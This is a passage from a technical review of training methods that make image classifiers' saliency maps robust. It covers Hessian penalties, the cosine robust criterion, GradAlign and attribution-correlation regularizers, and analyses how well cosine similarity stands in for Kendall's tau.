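Earlier methods penalized the Hessian $H$, which determines how quickly the gradient changes. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, add up the effect of the Hessian along a path of length $L$ from $x$ to $x'$. If $H^*$ is an upper limit on its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then

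$$\|g(x')-g(x)\|\le H^*L.$$

They therefore add $\zeta\|H\|_F^2$ to the loss. Computing this norm exactly would take a backward pass for every pixel, so they estimate it by drawing a vector $v$ of independent standard normal numbers and computing $\|Hv\|^2$, whose expected value is $\|H\|_F^2$. One backward pass gives the gradient $g$, and differentiating the single number $v^\top g$ gives $Hv$.

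The function $f(x)=5(x_1^2+x_2^2)$ has the gradients from the earlier example, $(2,1)$ at $(0.2,\,0.1)$ and $(1,2)$ at $(0.1,\,0.2)$. Its Hessian is 10 times the identity matrix, with a Frobenius norm of 14.1. Multiplying the function by 0.1 lowers the norm to 1.41 and reduces the squared penalty by 99%, but does not change the normalized maps.

Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, instead penalize the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures curvature in the most curved direction only. They also use the Hessian of the loss instead of the class score, because a ReLU network's score has no usable second derivative. Their approximation is

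$$\tilde H=W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W^\top,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the class scores and $p$ holds the predicted probabilities. This captures the curvature from turning scores into probabilities but omits the kinks of the ReLU units.

That omission matters for saliency maps. With two classes whose score gradients are $w_1$ and $w_2$, the approximation reduces to $p_1p_2(w_1-w_2)(w_1-w_2)^\top$. The loss gradient lies along $w_1-w_2$, and this matrix can only change it along the same line, so the penalty measures changes in the gradient's length but not in its direction. With more classes, the penalty also measures some changes in direction, because the loss gradient mixes the score gradients in proportions that depend on $p$. It still misses changes in the gradient of a single ReLU class score, because these occur only at the kinks, which the approximation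 leaves out.

Both penalties nevertheless improved measures that don't depend on the map's length. Dombrowski and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range to CIFAR-10 images. The Pearson correlation between clean and noisy gradient maps rose from 0.32 for an ordinary ReLU network to 0.73 for one trained with softplus, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the Hessian penalty. For IG maps, it rose from 0.53 to 0.82. With softplus and weight decay held fixed, a stronger Hessian penalty raised the correlation further, but a large penalty reduced accuracy.

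Wang and colleagues tested their penalty against attribution attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images. The penalty beat standard training on nearly all their measures, which included top-k intersection and Spearman's rank correlation. It performed about as well as min-max training, but IG-NORM gave the most stable maps. Scaling alone could not have produced these improvements, because multiplying a map by a positive constant doesn't change any of these measures.

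### The cosine robust criterion

Joo and colleagues call a criterion normalization invariant if it has the same value for any two networks whose gradients are identical after scaling to unit length. Euclidean distance fails this test, because multiplying the last layer by 0.1 also multiplies the distance by 0.1. They propose the cosine robust criterion, which passes:

$$C(x,\delta)=\tfrac12\Big(1-\cos\big(g(x+\delta),\,g(x)\big)\Big).$$

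It ranges from 0 for gradients in the same direction to 1 for gradients in opposite directions. For $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ it is 0.1, both before and after scaling.

The criterion applies to signed gradients, while many saliency maps show absolute values. Taking absolute values never lowers the cosine between two vectors, so the absolute maps are at least as well aligned as the gradients. However, a low criterion value does not guarantee a stable ranking. The earlier maps $(2.0,\,2.2)$ and $(2.2,\,2.0)$ rank their two entries in opposite orders, but the criterion is only 0.002.

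An upper bound shows how the criterion relates to the Hessian. Write $u=g(x)$ and $v=g(x+\delta)$, with hats for the vectors scaled to unit length. The criterion equals $\frac14\|\hat u-\hat v\|^2$. Since two unit vectors are never more than 2 apart, it is at most $\frac12\|\hat u-\hat v\|$. The difference between the unit vectors splits into two parts:

$$\hat u-\hat v=\frac{u-v}{\|v\|}+u\left(\frac1{\|u\|}-\frac1{\|v\|}\right).$$

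The last part has length $\big|\|v\|-\|u\|\big|/\|v\|$, which cannot exceed $\|u-v\|/\|v\|$. Both parts are therefore at most that long, so the criterion is at most $\|u-v\|/\|v\|$ as well. For a small perturbation, $v-u$ is approximately $H\delta$, which gives the bound in the paper:

$$C(x,\delta)\le\frac{\|\delta\|\,\|H(x)\|_F+O(\|\delta\|^2)}{\|g(x+\delta)\|}.$$

The Hessian penalties act only on the curvature in the numerator. Multiplying the class score by 0.1 shrinks the curvature and the gradient's length in the denominator equally, so the bound does not change. Training tightens the bound only if it reduces the curvature by a larger factor than it reduces the gradient's length.

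The bound is loose. In the example, the perturbation has length 0.14 and the Hessian norm is 14.1, so the numerator is 2.0. Dividing by the gradient's length of 2.24 gives 0.89, while the actual value is 0.1 and the maximum possible is 1. The bound also shrinks linearly with the perturbation's length, while the criterion shrinks quadratically. Joo and colleagues plotted a slightly tighter version, with $\|H\delta\|$ in the numerator, and found that it followed the measured cosine distance well on a small CIFAR-10 network. They use the bound to explain the role of gradient length, but train on the criterion itself.

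### One training step

The full loss adds a cosine term and a Euclidean term to the classification loss:

$$\ell(x,y;\theta)+\mathbb E_{\delta}\Big[\lambda_{\cos}C(x,\delta)+\lambda_2\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\Big],$$

where each entry of $\delta$ is a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. For each image, one training step runs as follows.

1. Compute the classification loss on the clean image.
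2. Compute the gradient of the true class score at the clean image, and treat it as a constant from then on.
3. Draw one random perturbation and add it to the image.
4. Compute the gradient of the same class score at the perturbed image.
5. Compute the cosine and Euclidean terms from the two gradients, add them to the classification loss, and update the weights.

When the clean gradient is held constant, the added terms affect the update only through the perturbed gradient. Joo and colleagues report that this made training about 25% faster without significantly affecting accuracy or stability.

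It does not prevent the gradients from shrinking. With $(2,1)$ held constant, the Euclidean term is lowest when $(1,2)$ shrinks to 0.8 times its length. The same weights produce both gradients, so the clean gradient is likely to shrink too, which gives the next step a smaller target.

The Euclidean term is closely related to the Hessian penalty. For a small random perturbation, the expected squared distance between the two gradients is approximately $\varepsilon^2\|H\|_F^2/3$. Unlike the Hessian penalty, the term also penalizes jumps in a ReLU network's gradient, because it compares gradients at inputs a finite distance apart.

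A random perturbation may change the gradient far less than the worst one does. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network is curved in only one direction, and that direction involves all 3,072 pixel values equally. An attacker who moves every value by $\varepsilon$ along it changes the gradient $\sqrt{3\times3072}=96$ times as much as a typical random perturbation does. This is an extreme case, but it shows why stability under random noise is weak evidence of stability under attack. Joo and colleagues describe their goal as probable robustness and do not claim to cover the worst case.

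### Why the Euclidean term stays

The cosine criterion does not limit how much a gradient's length can vary. Suppose the gradient at distance $t$ from the image is $(1-t)\,(2,1)$, and training covers distances up to 0.99. At 0.99, the gradient is $(0.02,\,0.01)$, which still points in the original direction, so the cosine term is zero over the whole training range. At 1.01, the gradient is $(-0.02,\,-0.01)$, which points the opposite way. The Euclidean term would have penalized the shrinking gradient, because the gradients at the image and at distance 0.99 are 2.2 apart.

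Joo and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that a cosine term alone could make training unstable and could generalize poorly beyond the training points. Very short gradients can also produce very large updates, because the derivative of the cosine with respect to a gradient is inversely proportional to that gradient's length.

Related evidence comes from a loss with a different target. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that when cosine similarity was used to align the gradient of the loss with an edge map of the image, the similarity was still 0.00 after 27 epochs. Aligning the gradient of the true class score with the edge map did work, so the choice of gradient may have mattered more than the use of cosine similarity.

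Joo and colleagues do not include a network trained with the cosine term alone in their main results, so those results do not show how much the Euclidean term helps. The researchers do report that too much weight on the cosine term can produce maps that highlight edges regardless of the input.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100

The main experiments used ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Every network, including the one with standard training, used softplus with $\beta=3$, so the activation function does not explain the differences between them.

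Random-perturbation similarity is the average cosine similarity between the saliency map of a clean image and the maps of randomly perturbed copies, with changes of up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Insertion starts from a black image and restores the pixels in order of their saliency scores. The insertion score is the average probability of the true class as the pixels are restored, in percent. Adversarial insertion orders the pixels by the saliency map of an attacked image. The attack changes each pixel by up to 2/255 over 100 steps to make the map resemble a picture frame around the edge of the image.

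The table gives random-perturbation similarity, insertion and adversarial insertion for gradient maps.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.724, 40.8, 31.7 | 0.790, 39.8, 29.8 |
| Hessian penalty | 0.864, 46.6, 38.3 | 0.830, 42.4, 33.6 |
| Euclidean term only | 0.908, 49.3, 43.3 | 0.913, 44.2, 35.4 |
| Euclidean and cosine terms | 0.931, 53.4, 48.9 | 0.942, 45.2, 37.0 |

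The combined loss has the best scores on both datasets, but the Euclidean term accounts for most of the improvement in similarity. On CIFAR-10, the Euclidean term raised similarity by 0.184 over standard training, and the cosine term added another 0.023. On ImageNet-100, the gains were 0.123 and 0.029. A network could lower the Euclidean term just by shrinking its gradients, but these networks clearly aligned them as well.

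For each method, Joo and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest gradient-map similarity while lowering clean accuracy by at most about one percentage point. This somewhat favors the combined loss, because it has two weights to tune and similarity is also one of the reported results.

A network can score higher on adversarial insertion because its map resists the attack or because its clean map was better. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered the insertion score by 9.1 points after standard training and by 4.5 after training with the combined loss. On ImageNet-100, the drops were 10.0 and 8.2 points. Most of the 7.2-point improvement in adversarial insertion on ImageNet-100 therefore comes from a higher insertion score on clean images. A network that is more confident about partly black images would also score higher, even if it ranked the pixels no better.

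The benefit of the cosine term depends on the type of map. Multiplying the gradient by the image gave results similar to those for the plain gradient. But for guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, Joo and colleagues report a similarity on CIFAR-10 of 0.976 with the Euclidean term alone and 0.974 with both terms. They did not test IG maps.

Besides cosine similarity, Joo and colleagues computed Pearson correlation and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images. All three depend on the sizes of the scores. Insertion uses only their order, but two very different orders can produce the same insertion score. None of these measures is τ or top-k intersection, so the experiments provide only indirect evidence that the ranking became more stable.

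### Comparison with ART

Joo and colleagues also compared their loss with ART on CIFAR-10, using a three-layer convolutional network because ART required too much compute to run on ResNet-18. The table shows the results for gradient maps.

| Training | Random-perturbation similarity | Adversarial insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 29.1 |
| ART | 0.837 | 34.0 |
| Euclidean term only | 0.881 | 33.4 |
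| Euclidean and cosine terms | 0.895 | 35.8 |

A network can thus learn stable maps without using the image as a reference. Even the Euclidean term alone beat ART on random-perturbation similarity, which involves no attack. Singh and colleagues had found that a Euclidean loss between clean and perturbed gradients did far worse than ART, but they tested IG maps under attack. On adversarial insertion, which also involves an attack, ART did slightly better than the Euclidean term.

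The comparison only partly answers the question that ART's ablation left open. Adding a cosine term to a Euclidean one brought a modest improvement, much smaller than the gain from replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance in that ablation. But the two effects are hard to compare because the comparison didn't include a network trained on the cosine term alone.

### A similar penalty for adversarial training

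Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, had already used almost the same cosine penalty to make predictions more robust. Their regularizer, GradAlign, is one minus the cosine between the gradients at an image and at a random nearby input. It uses gradients of the loss rather than of the class score, and has no Euclidean term.

GradAlign fixes a failure in a version of min-max training that reduces computation by replacing the inner search with a single step. This step moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, and it finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is constant within the allowed range. Around epoch 23 of a single-step CIFAR-10 run with $\varepsilon=8/255$, accuracy under a multi-step attack suddenly fell from 40.1% to zero, and the cosine between loss gradients at nearby inputs fell from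 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. GradAlign prevented this collapse, even with larger perturbations.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found out how gradients can lose alignment. In a network with one layer of four filters, training had turned one filter into an edge detector that amplified pixel noise. A small random perturbation switched on many of this filter's ReLU units, which changed the direction of the gradient. Removing the filter raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not identify individual filters responsible for the loss of alignment.

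GradAlign would not necessarily stabilize a single class's saliency map. Adding the same function of the input to every class score changes the gradient of each score but leaves the probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient unchanged. The loss gradients at two inputs can therefore match perfectly while the class's saliency maps differ. Andriushchenko and Flammarion evaluated accuracy under attack, not the stability of saliency maps.

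### Stable gradients from a high learning rate

A more recent method needs no penalty. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) train with a learning rate just below the level at which training diverges. These large steps steer training away from solutions where a small change in the weights sharply raises the loss. Under assumptions that include training close to convergence, they prove that a higher learning rate also lowers the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian.

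Joo and colleagues' argument implies that this result does not guarantee aligned gradients, because it ignores the gradient's length. However, Mehrpanah and colleagues measured direction in their experiments. They scaled the gradient of the log-probability to unit length and searched for the perturbation that changed it most, while penalizing changes in the output. A score of 0 means no change in direction, and the maximum is about 2.

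On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 scored 0.61 with standard training, 0.21 with adversarial training and 0.10 with a high learning rate. It scored 0.11 with a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, but training took about four times as long. The scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for standard training. A vision transformer already scored 0.11 with standard training, and the high learning rate lowered this only to 0.07.

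The length penalty rewards shrinking the gradient, yet the gradient's direction also became much more stable. Mehrpanah and colleagues did not include a cosine penalty in their comparison, so it is unclear whether one would still help a network trained with a high learning rate.

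## The link between Kendall's rank correlation and cosine similarity

Joo and colleagues chose cosine similarity because it ignores a gradient's length, but that alone doesn't make it a good substitute for τ. Wang and Kong tried to justify the substitution with a theorem stating that, under certain premises, a map with a lower cosine similarity to a reference also has a lower expected τ. They based a training regularizer on this result. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* also relies on it to justify guaranteeing a minimum cosine similarity under attack instead of a minimum τ.

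### The theorem

Let $Y=(y_1,\dots,y_d)$ be a reference map, for instance the map of a clean image, and let $X$ and $X'$ be two maps to compare with it. The theorem has these premises:

- $X$ and $X'$ have no negative entries. $Y$ is random, and each of its entries follows a positive-valued distribution.
- A chain of maps $X=X_1,X_2,\dots,X_N=X'$ leads from one map to the other. Each step either exchanges two entries or multiplies one entry by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
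- Cosine similarity to the reference never rises along the chain, so $\cos(X_i,Y)\ge\cos(X_{i+1},Y)$ at every step.

The conclusion is

$$\mathbb E[\tau(X,Y)]\ \ge\ \mathbb E[\tau(X',Y)],$$

where the expectation runs over the references that satisfy the cosine inequalities. The theorem thus compares two maps on average. It does not convert a given cosine into a value of τ, and it does not promise anything about one particular image. Wang and Kong assume that a suitable chain exists.

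### Swapping two scores

The proof treats the two kinds of step separately. Number the features so that $x_1>x_2>\dots>x_d$, and exchange the entries of features $p$ and $q$, with $p<q$. The length of the map stays the same, so the cosine falls only if

$$(x_p-x_q)(y_p-y_q)>0.$$

Since $x_p>x_q$, the reference must also rank $p$ above $q$. The two maps ranked this pair in the same order before the exchange and rank it in opposite orders afterwards, which lowers τ.

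The exchange also reverses the order of $p$ and $q$ relative to every feature $i$ that $X$ ranks between them. For each such $i$, the resulting loss in τ is proportional to $\mathrm{sign}(y_p-y_i)+\mathrm{sign}(y_i-y_q)$. Both signs are positive if $y_i$ lies between $y_q$ and $y_p$, and they cancel if it lies outside that range. The sum is never negative, so these features cannot offset the loss from the pair $(p,q)$ itself.

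Wang and Kong state this result as an expectation, but it holds for every single reference. It doesn't need non-negative entries either.

### Shrinking one score

The other kind of step multiplies the largest score $x_1$ by $\alpha$ so that it lands between $x_2$ and $x_3$. Only the pair (1, 2) changes order. τ falls if $y_1>y_2$ and rises if $y_1<y_2$, so we need to know which inequality is more likely when the cosine falls.

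Scale $X$ and $Y$ to unit length, and let $A$ be the length of $X$ after the shrinking. If the cosine falls, then

$$y_1\ge K y_2,\qquad K=\frac{(1-A)\,x_2}{(A-\alpha)\,x_1}.$$

Deriving this inequality means dropping the terms for features 3 to $d$, which is valid because no entry is negative. If $K\ge1$, the reference must rank feature 1 at least as high as feature 2, and τ cannot rise. If $K<1$, the cosine can fall even though $y_1<y_2$. Wang and Kong then argue from probabilities:

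$$P(y_1\ge y_2\mid y_1\ge Ky_2)=\frac{P(y_1\ge y_2)}{P(y_1\ge Ky_2)}\ge\frac12.$$

The last inequality requires $P(y_1\ge y_2)$ to be at least one half. This holds if the two entries are independent and identically distributed, or more generally if exchanging them leaves the distribution of $Y$ unchanged. This symmetry is not among the theorem's stated premises, and real saliency maps may well lack it. For example, if most photographs show an object in the middle, a corner pixel will usually score lower than a central one.

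A map with two features shows what the symmetry does. Shrink $(3,2)$ to $(1,2)$.

| Reference | Cosine before and after | τ before and after |
|---|---|---|
| (11, 10) | 0.989, 0.933 | 1, −1 |
| (10, 11) | 0.970, 0.963 | −1, 1 |

The cosine falls in both rows, but τ rises in the second. If the two references are equally likely, the average τ is zero before and after the step, so the theorem's inequality holds with equality. If $(10,11)$ is more likely, the average τ rises even though the cosine falls in both rows.

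The same pairing works in general. Whenever a shrinking step lowers the cosine for a reference with $y_1<y_2$, it also lowers the cosine for the reference with those two entries swapped. With symmetry, τ is therefore at least as likely to fall as to rise. This argument uses the actual cosine condition, whereas the published proof uses the weaker inequality $y_1\ge Ky_2$. This argument also works for maps with negative entries.

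### Chains of more than one step

The result for longer chains does not follow trivially by induction, although Wang and Kong say it does. The expectation covers only references that satisfy the inequalities of every step, and a later step can remove the symmetry that an earlier one depends on.

In the chain $(4,3,2)\to(1,3,2)\to(2,3,1)$, each vector is compared with a reference whose three entries are independent and uniform between 10 and 11. The first step shrinks the first entry and lowers the cosine for every such reference. The second step swaps the scores of features 1 and 3, which lowers the cosine exactly when $y_3>y_1$. The cosine therefore falls at both steps for three of the six equally likely orders of the reference scores.

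| Order of the reference scores | τ with (4, 3, 2) | τ with (2, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $y_3>y_1>y_2$ | −1/3 | −1 |
| $y_3>y_2>y_1$ | −1 | −1/3 |
| $y_2>y_3>y_1$ | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | −5/9 | −1/3 |

All the premises hold, including the unstated symmetry, yet the expected τ rises from −0.56 to −0.33. The theorem as stated is therefore false for chains that mix the two operations. It holds for a single step, given symmetry. It also holds for a chain of swaps alone, of any length, because a swap that lowers the cosine cannot raise τ for any reference.

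### The simulations

Wang and Kong also simulated 1,000 random vectors with 10,000 entries each and found that τ rose with cosine similarity. They do not report the distribution they drew from. A variance formula in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2010) gives τ between two independent vectors of this length a standard deviation of about 0.007. Nearly all independent draws would therefore have a τ within 0.02 of zero, far below the values of 0.5 to 0.9 that matter for a defense. The plot shows how τ relates to cosine similarity in that range only if Wang and Kong deliberately generated correlated vectors.

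In a separate simulation, they searched for suitable chains between random maps with up to 10 entries and found one in at least 80% of cases. Searching larger maps takes too much computation, though they point out that the number of possible chains grows quickly with the number of entries. Even a high success rate would not establish the link between τ and cosine similarity, because a chain with falling cosines does not guarantee a falling τ.

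### Maps with a high cosine and a low τ

Individual maps can depart a long way from the average pattern.

| Reference | Map | Cosine | Pearson | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 3, 2, 1) | (10, 1, 2, 3) | 0.965 | 0.920 | 0 |
| (10, 3, 2, 1) | (4, 3, 2, 1) | 0.923 | 0.885 | 1 |
| (10, 11, 12) | (12, 11, 10) | 0.989 | −1 | −1 |

With the reference $(10,3,2,1)$, cosine similarity is higher for $(10,1,2,3)$, which reverses the order of three of the four features, than for $(4,3,2,1)$, which ranks all four correctly. This does not contradict the theorem, because no permitted chain leads from $(10,1,2,3)$ to $(4,3,2,1)$. Scores can only shrink or swap places, so the 4 must come from the 10, and the 3, 2 and 1 must keep their values. Shrinking 10 to 4 does not change any ranks. Any change in τ must therefore come from swaps, and a swap that lowers the cosine cannot raise τ from 0 to 1.

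The reversed map $(12,11,10)$ alone cannot contradict the theorem, which compares two maps. But the chain $(12,11,10)\to(12,6,10)\to(3,6,10)$ only shrinks entries, and its cosine with the reference $(10,11,12)$ falls from 0.989 to 0.957 and then 0.939, while τ rises from −1 to −1/3 and then to 1. The chain meets the theorem's premises for this reference, so it fails to contradict the theorem only because the theorem is about an average over references.

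A high cosine does guarantee the order of features whose scores are far enough apart. If two maps of unit length have cosine similarity $c$, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$. The gap between any two entries can change by at most $\sqrt2$ times that distance, so two features keep their order if their gap in the reference exceeds

$$2\sqrt{1-c}.$$

For $c=0.99$, the guarantee covers only pairs of scores that differ by at least 0.2, which is about 11 times the root-mean-square score of 0.018 in a unit-length CIFAR-10 map. Guaranteeing the order of two scores that differ by 0.018 would require a cosine above 0.9999. A certified minimum cosine has the same limit, so it guarantees very little about the ranking unless the gaps between scores are also known.

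### A formula for normally distributed scores

Statistics offers a more precise link than the theorem does. Treat each feature as one draw of two numbers, its score in the clean map and its score in the attacked map. If these pairs are independent draws from a bivariate normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the expected rank correlation is

$$\mathbb E[\tau]=\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho.$$

Xu and colleagues credit this result to Esscher. Hansen and Luo (2023), in *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation*, trace the underlying relation to Greiner in 1909 and extend it to elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution and some with much heavier tails. They found that the relation was also a good approximation for two distributions outside this family, one built from uniform variables and one from exponential variables, but they caution that other distributions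 can depart from it substantially. Neighboring pixels are also not independent, so the formula is at best approximate for saliency maps.

If $\theta$ is the angle whose cosine is $\rho$, the formula becomes $\tau=1-2\theta/\pi$, with $\theta$ in radians. Every 9 degrees between the maps lowers $\tau$ by 0.1. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.33, 0.9 to 0.71, and 0.99 to 0.91. The same increase in $\rho$ raises $\tau$ more when $\rho$ is already high. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 0.20 to $\tau$, compared with 0.07 for going from 0.50 to 0.59.

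However, $\rho$ is a Pearson correlation, so the formula applies to cosine similarity only when the two measures are close. Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity* that this happens when the scores in each map average about zero. The theorem assumes non-negative maps, but the loss that Wang and Kong wrote down compares signed IG maps. Positive and negative scores partly cancel, which brings the mean closer to zero, so the normal formula may describe their loss better than their theorem does.

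Using signed scores has a drawback, because people often rank features by absolute value. The signed maps $(-1.0,\,0.9)$ and $(-0.9,\,1.0)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.994 and a τ of 1, but their absolute values have a τ of −1. A loss on signed maps could therefore preserve the signed order but leave the order in a heat map of absolute values unstable.

### Would Pearson correlation be better?

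Adding the same constant to every score changes the cosine but neither the Pearson correlation nor τ. Egghe and Leydesdorff (2009), in *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure*, derive the exact relation between the two measures for maps with positive entries. Let $a$ and $b$ be each map's sum divided by its length, and $n$ the number of features. Then

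$$r=\frac{\cos-ab/n}{\sqrt{1-a^2/n}\,\sqrt{1-b^2/n}}.$$

Two maps with a Pearson correlation of zero thus have a cosine of $ab/n$. For exponentially distributed scores, this cosine is about 0.5, and a cosine of 0.75 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of only 0.5.

As long as $a$ and $b$ stay fixed, the relation is linear, and raising either measure raises the other. This may no longer hold when training changes the shape of the maps. Flatter maps bring $ab/n$ closer to 1, so a network trained on absolute maps could raise the cosine by spreading its scores more evenly, without preserving their order.

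*What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) measured how similar a network's internal feature maps remain when the input image is transformed. Cosine similarity scores had a correlation of 0.63 with activation size, compared with 0.11 for scores based on Pearson correlation, so the paper uses Pearson.

Wang and Kong reject Pearson correlation as unstable for maps whose scores have almost no variance. Let $x$ be such a map, and add or subtract a small perturbation $\eta$. Both $x+\eta$ and $x-\eta$ are close to $x$, yet their Pearson correlations with $x$ can have opposite signs. The reason is that the numerator is

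$$\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathrm{Cov}(x,\eta).$$

If the variance is negligible, switching the sign of $\eta$ switches the sign of the expression. The denominator is also small, so the correlation can be large and positive or large and negative.

The algebra is right, but the variance is negligible next to the covariance only if the perturbation varies much more from feature to feature than the map does. In that case the ranking is unstable too. For $x=(1.00,\,1.01,\,1.02)$ and $\eta=(0.02,\,0,\,-0.02)$, adding $\eta$ reverses the order of the features, while subtracting it preserves the order. Pearson correlation and τ are both −1 in the first case and 1 in the second, but the cosine is 0.9999 in both. Pearson correlation is a better stand-in for τ here because of the behavior that Wang and Kong object to.

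Their objection is stronger as a point about optimization. The derivative of the Pearson correlation grows as a map gets flatter, so nearly flat maps could cause very large updates. But saliency maps are rarely flat. *SmoothGrad* (2017) reports that a few pixels usually have far higher gradients than the average, and that a map can look almost entirely black unless the software caps scores at around the 99th percentile. Dividing a map by its sum makes its variance tiny, but this does not matter because Pearson correlation ignores scale.

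Wang and Kong also plotted Pearson correlation against τ for their simulated vectors and found more scatter than with cosine similarity. By Egghe and Leydesdorff's formula, the two plots would look alike if $a$ and $b$ were the same for all vectors, so the extra scatter must come from differences in the vectors' shapes. It may not appear with saliency maps.

### When a few large scores dominate

Pearson correlation doesn't solve the problem with the reference $(10,3,2,1)$, where it also prefers the scrambled map. A general coefficient due to Daniels, which Xu and colleagues describe, shows why:

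$$\Gamma=\frac{\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}b_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}^2\ \sum_{i,j}b_{ij}^2}}.$$

$\Gamma$ is the Pearson correlation when $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ are the gaps between features $i$ and $j$ in the two maps, and τ when they are only the signs of those gaps. Pearson correlation thus weights each pair of features by the size of its gaps, while τ counts every pair equally. In the map $(10,3,2,1)$, the three pairs that include feature 1 make up 97% of the sum of squared gaps but only half of the pairs. Cosine similarity has the same bias, because feature 1 accounts for 88% of the map's squared length.

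Xu and colleagues work out how far this can go. They mix a normal distribution with a small share $\epsilon$ of outliers that have a much larger spread and a correlation of their own, $\rho'$. As the outliers grow, the expected Pearson correlation approaches $\rho'$, no matter how rare they are. The expected τ approaches

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\big[(1-2\epsilon)\arcsin\rho+2\epsilon\arcsin\rho'\big].$$

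Suppose an attack leaves the very large scores of 1% of pixels unchanged and completely scrambles the scores of the other 99%. Pearson correlation then approaches 1, but τ is only 0.02. For signed scores with a mean of zero, cosine similarity approaches 1 as well.

This gap appears when the large scores are stable and the small ones are not. That could easily happen in a saliency map, because a small perturbation is more likely to reorder small scores. Heavy tails alone don't cause the gap. If the large and small scores are equally well correlated, the mixture is an elliptical distribution and the arcsine formula still holds.

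Zhelezniak and colleagues measured how well different similarity measures between word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in language software, matched human judgments. On SimLex-999, a standard set of word pairs, GloVe vectors, which contain extreme outliers, scored 40.8 with cosine similarity and 46.0 with τ. Word2vec vectors, whose entries are close to normally distributed, scored 44.2 with cosine similarity and 44.0 with τ.

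Cosine similarity is therefore a reasonable surrogate for τ when signed scores average about zero, no small group of features dominates the map, and large and small scores are about equally stable. When a few scores dominate, a cosine loss mainly stabilizes those few, which may be enough for a user who only wants to know the most important region. But the loss does little at the top-$k$ cutoff, where the gaps between scores are often small. Losses on score gaps target this cutoff directly.

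Training on a smoothed version of τ would avoid some of these problems. *Enhancing Logits Distillation with Plug&Play Kendall's τ Ranking Loss* (2024) trains a small network to rank classes in the same order as a larger one, using a version of τ that replaces the sign function with tanh, a smooth curve from −1 to 1. *DiffKendall* (2023) uses a smoothed τ instead of cosine similarity to recognize new classes from a few labeled examples. On two datasets, this raised accuracy by 2.39 and 2.16 percentage points with one example per class, and by 1.53 and 1.57 points with five.

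A ranking of 100 classes has 4,950 pairs, but a saliency map for a CIFAR-10 image has 4.7 million, and one for a 224 by 224 color image has about 11 billion, so training would have to sample pairs. When the gaps between scores are small, tanh is nearly linear and the smoothed τ becomes proportional to the covariance, which again gives the most weight to the largest scores. Multiplying the gaps by a large factor before applying tanh brings the loss closer to τ, but it also makes the derivative almost zero for most pairs.

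## Regularizers that correlate integrated gradients

Two training methods include the similarity between saliency maps in the loss. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues use Pearson correlation in *FAR*, while Wang and Kong use cosine similarity. Unlike IG-NORM, both compare the IG maps a user would see for the clean and perturbed images, each computed with a black baseline. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the perturbed image.

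### Searching for the least correlated map

The main objective of Ivankay and colleagues, adversarial attributional training (AdvAAT), is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\Big\{\ell(x',y;\theta)+\lambda\,\tfrac12\big(1-r(\mathrm{IG}(x'),\mathrm{IG}(x))\big)\Big\}\Big],$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation. The map term ranges from 0 for perfectly correlated maps to 1 for perfectly opposed ones. For the earlier pair of four-feature maps, whose Pearson correlation is 0.40, it is 0.30.

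The inner search takes seven gradient steps on the pixels to increase the expression in braces, so it tends to find images that the network misclassifies and whose maps have changed. Ivankay and colleagues use softplus only for the second derivatives in this search, so the maps still come from the ReLU network.

A variant called AAT computes the classification loss on the clean image, and its search increases only the map term. As published, this search starts at the clean image, where the two maps are identical. The map term is at its minimum there, so its derivative is zero and the search could not move without a random start. The appendix lists three restarts, which may provide the random start.

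Ivankay and colleagues attacked IG maps on five datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet photographs into a few broad classes. The table gives top-k intersection and τ, averaged over three runs.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43%, 0.10 | 43%, 0.20 | 17%, −0.02 | 39%, 0.19 | 8%, 0.20 |
| Min-max on the loss | 52%, 0.19 | 71%, 0.58 | 66%, 0.66 | 72%, 0.64 | 81%, 0.78 |
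| AAT | 76%, 0.72 | 80%, 0.82 | 86%, 0.70 | 75%, 0.79 | 91%, 0.78 |
| AdvAAT | 77%, 0.73 | 81%, 0.82 | 90%, 0.71 | 84%, 0.80 | 90%, 0.79 |

On CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, AdvAAT mostly stabilized the top-ranked pixels. Compared with min-max training, it raised top-k intersection by 24 and 9 points, respectively, but τ by only 0.05 and 0.01. This fits the earlier observation that Pearson correlation gives the most weight to the largest scores.

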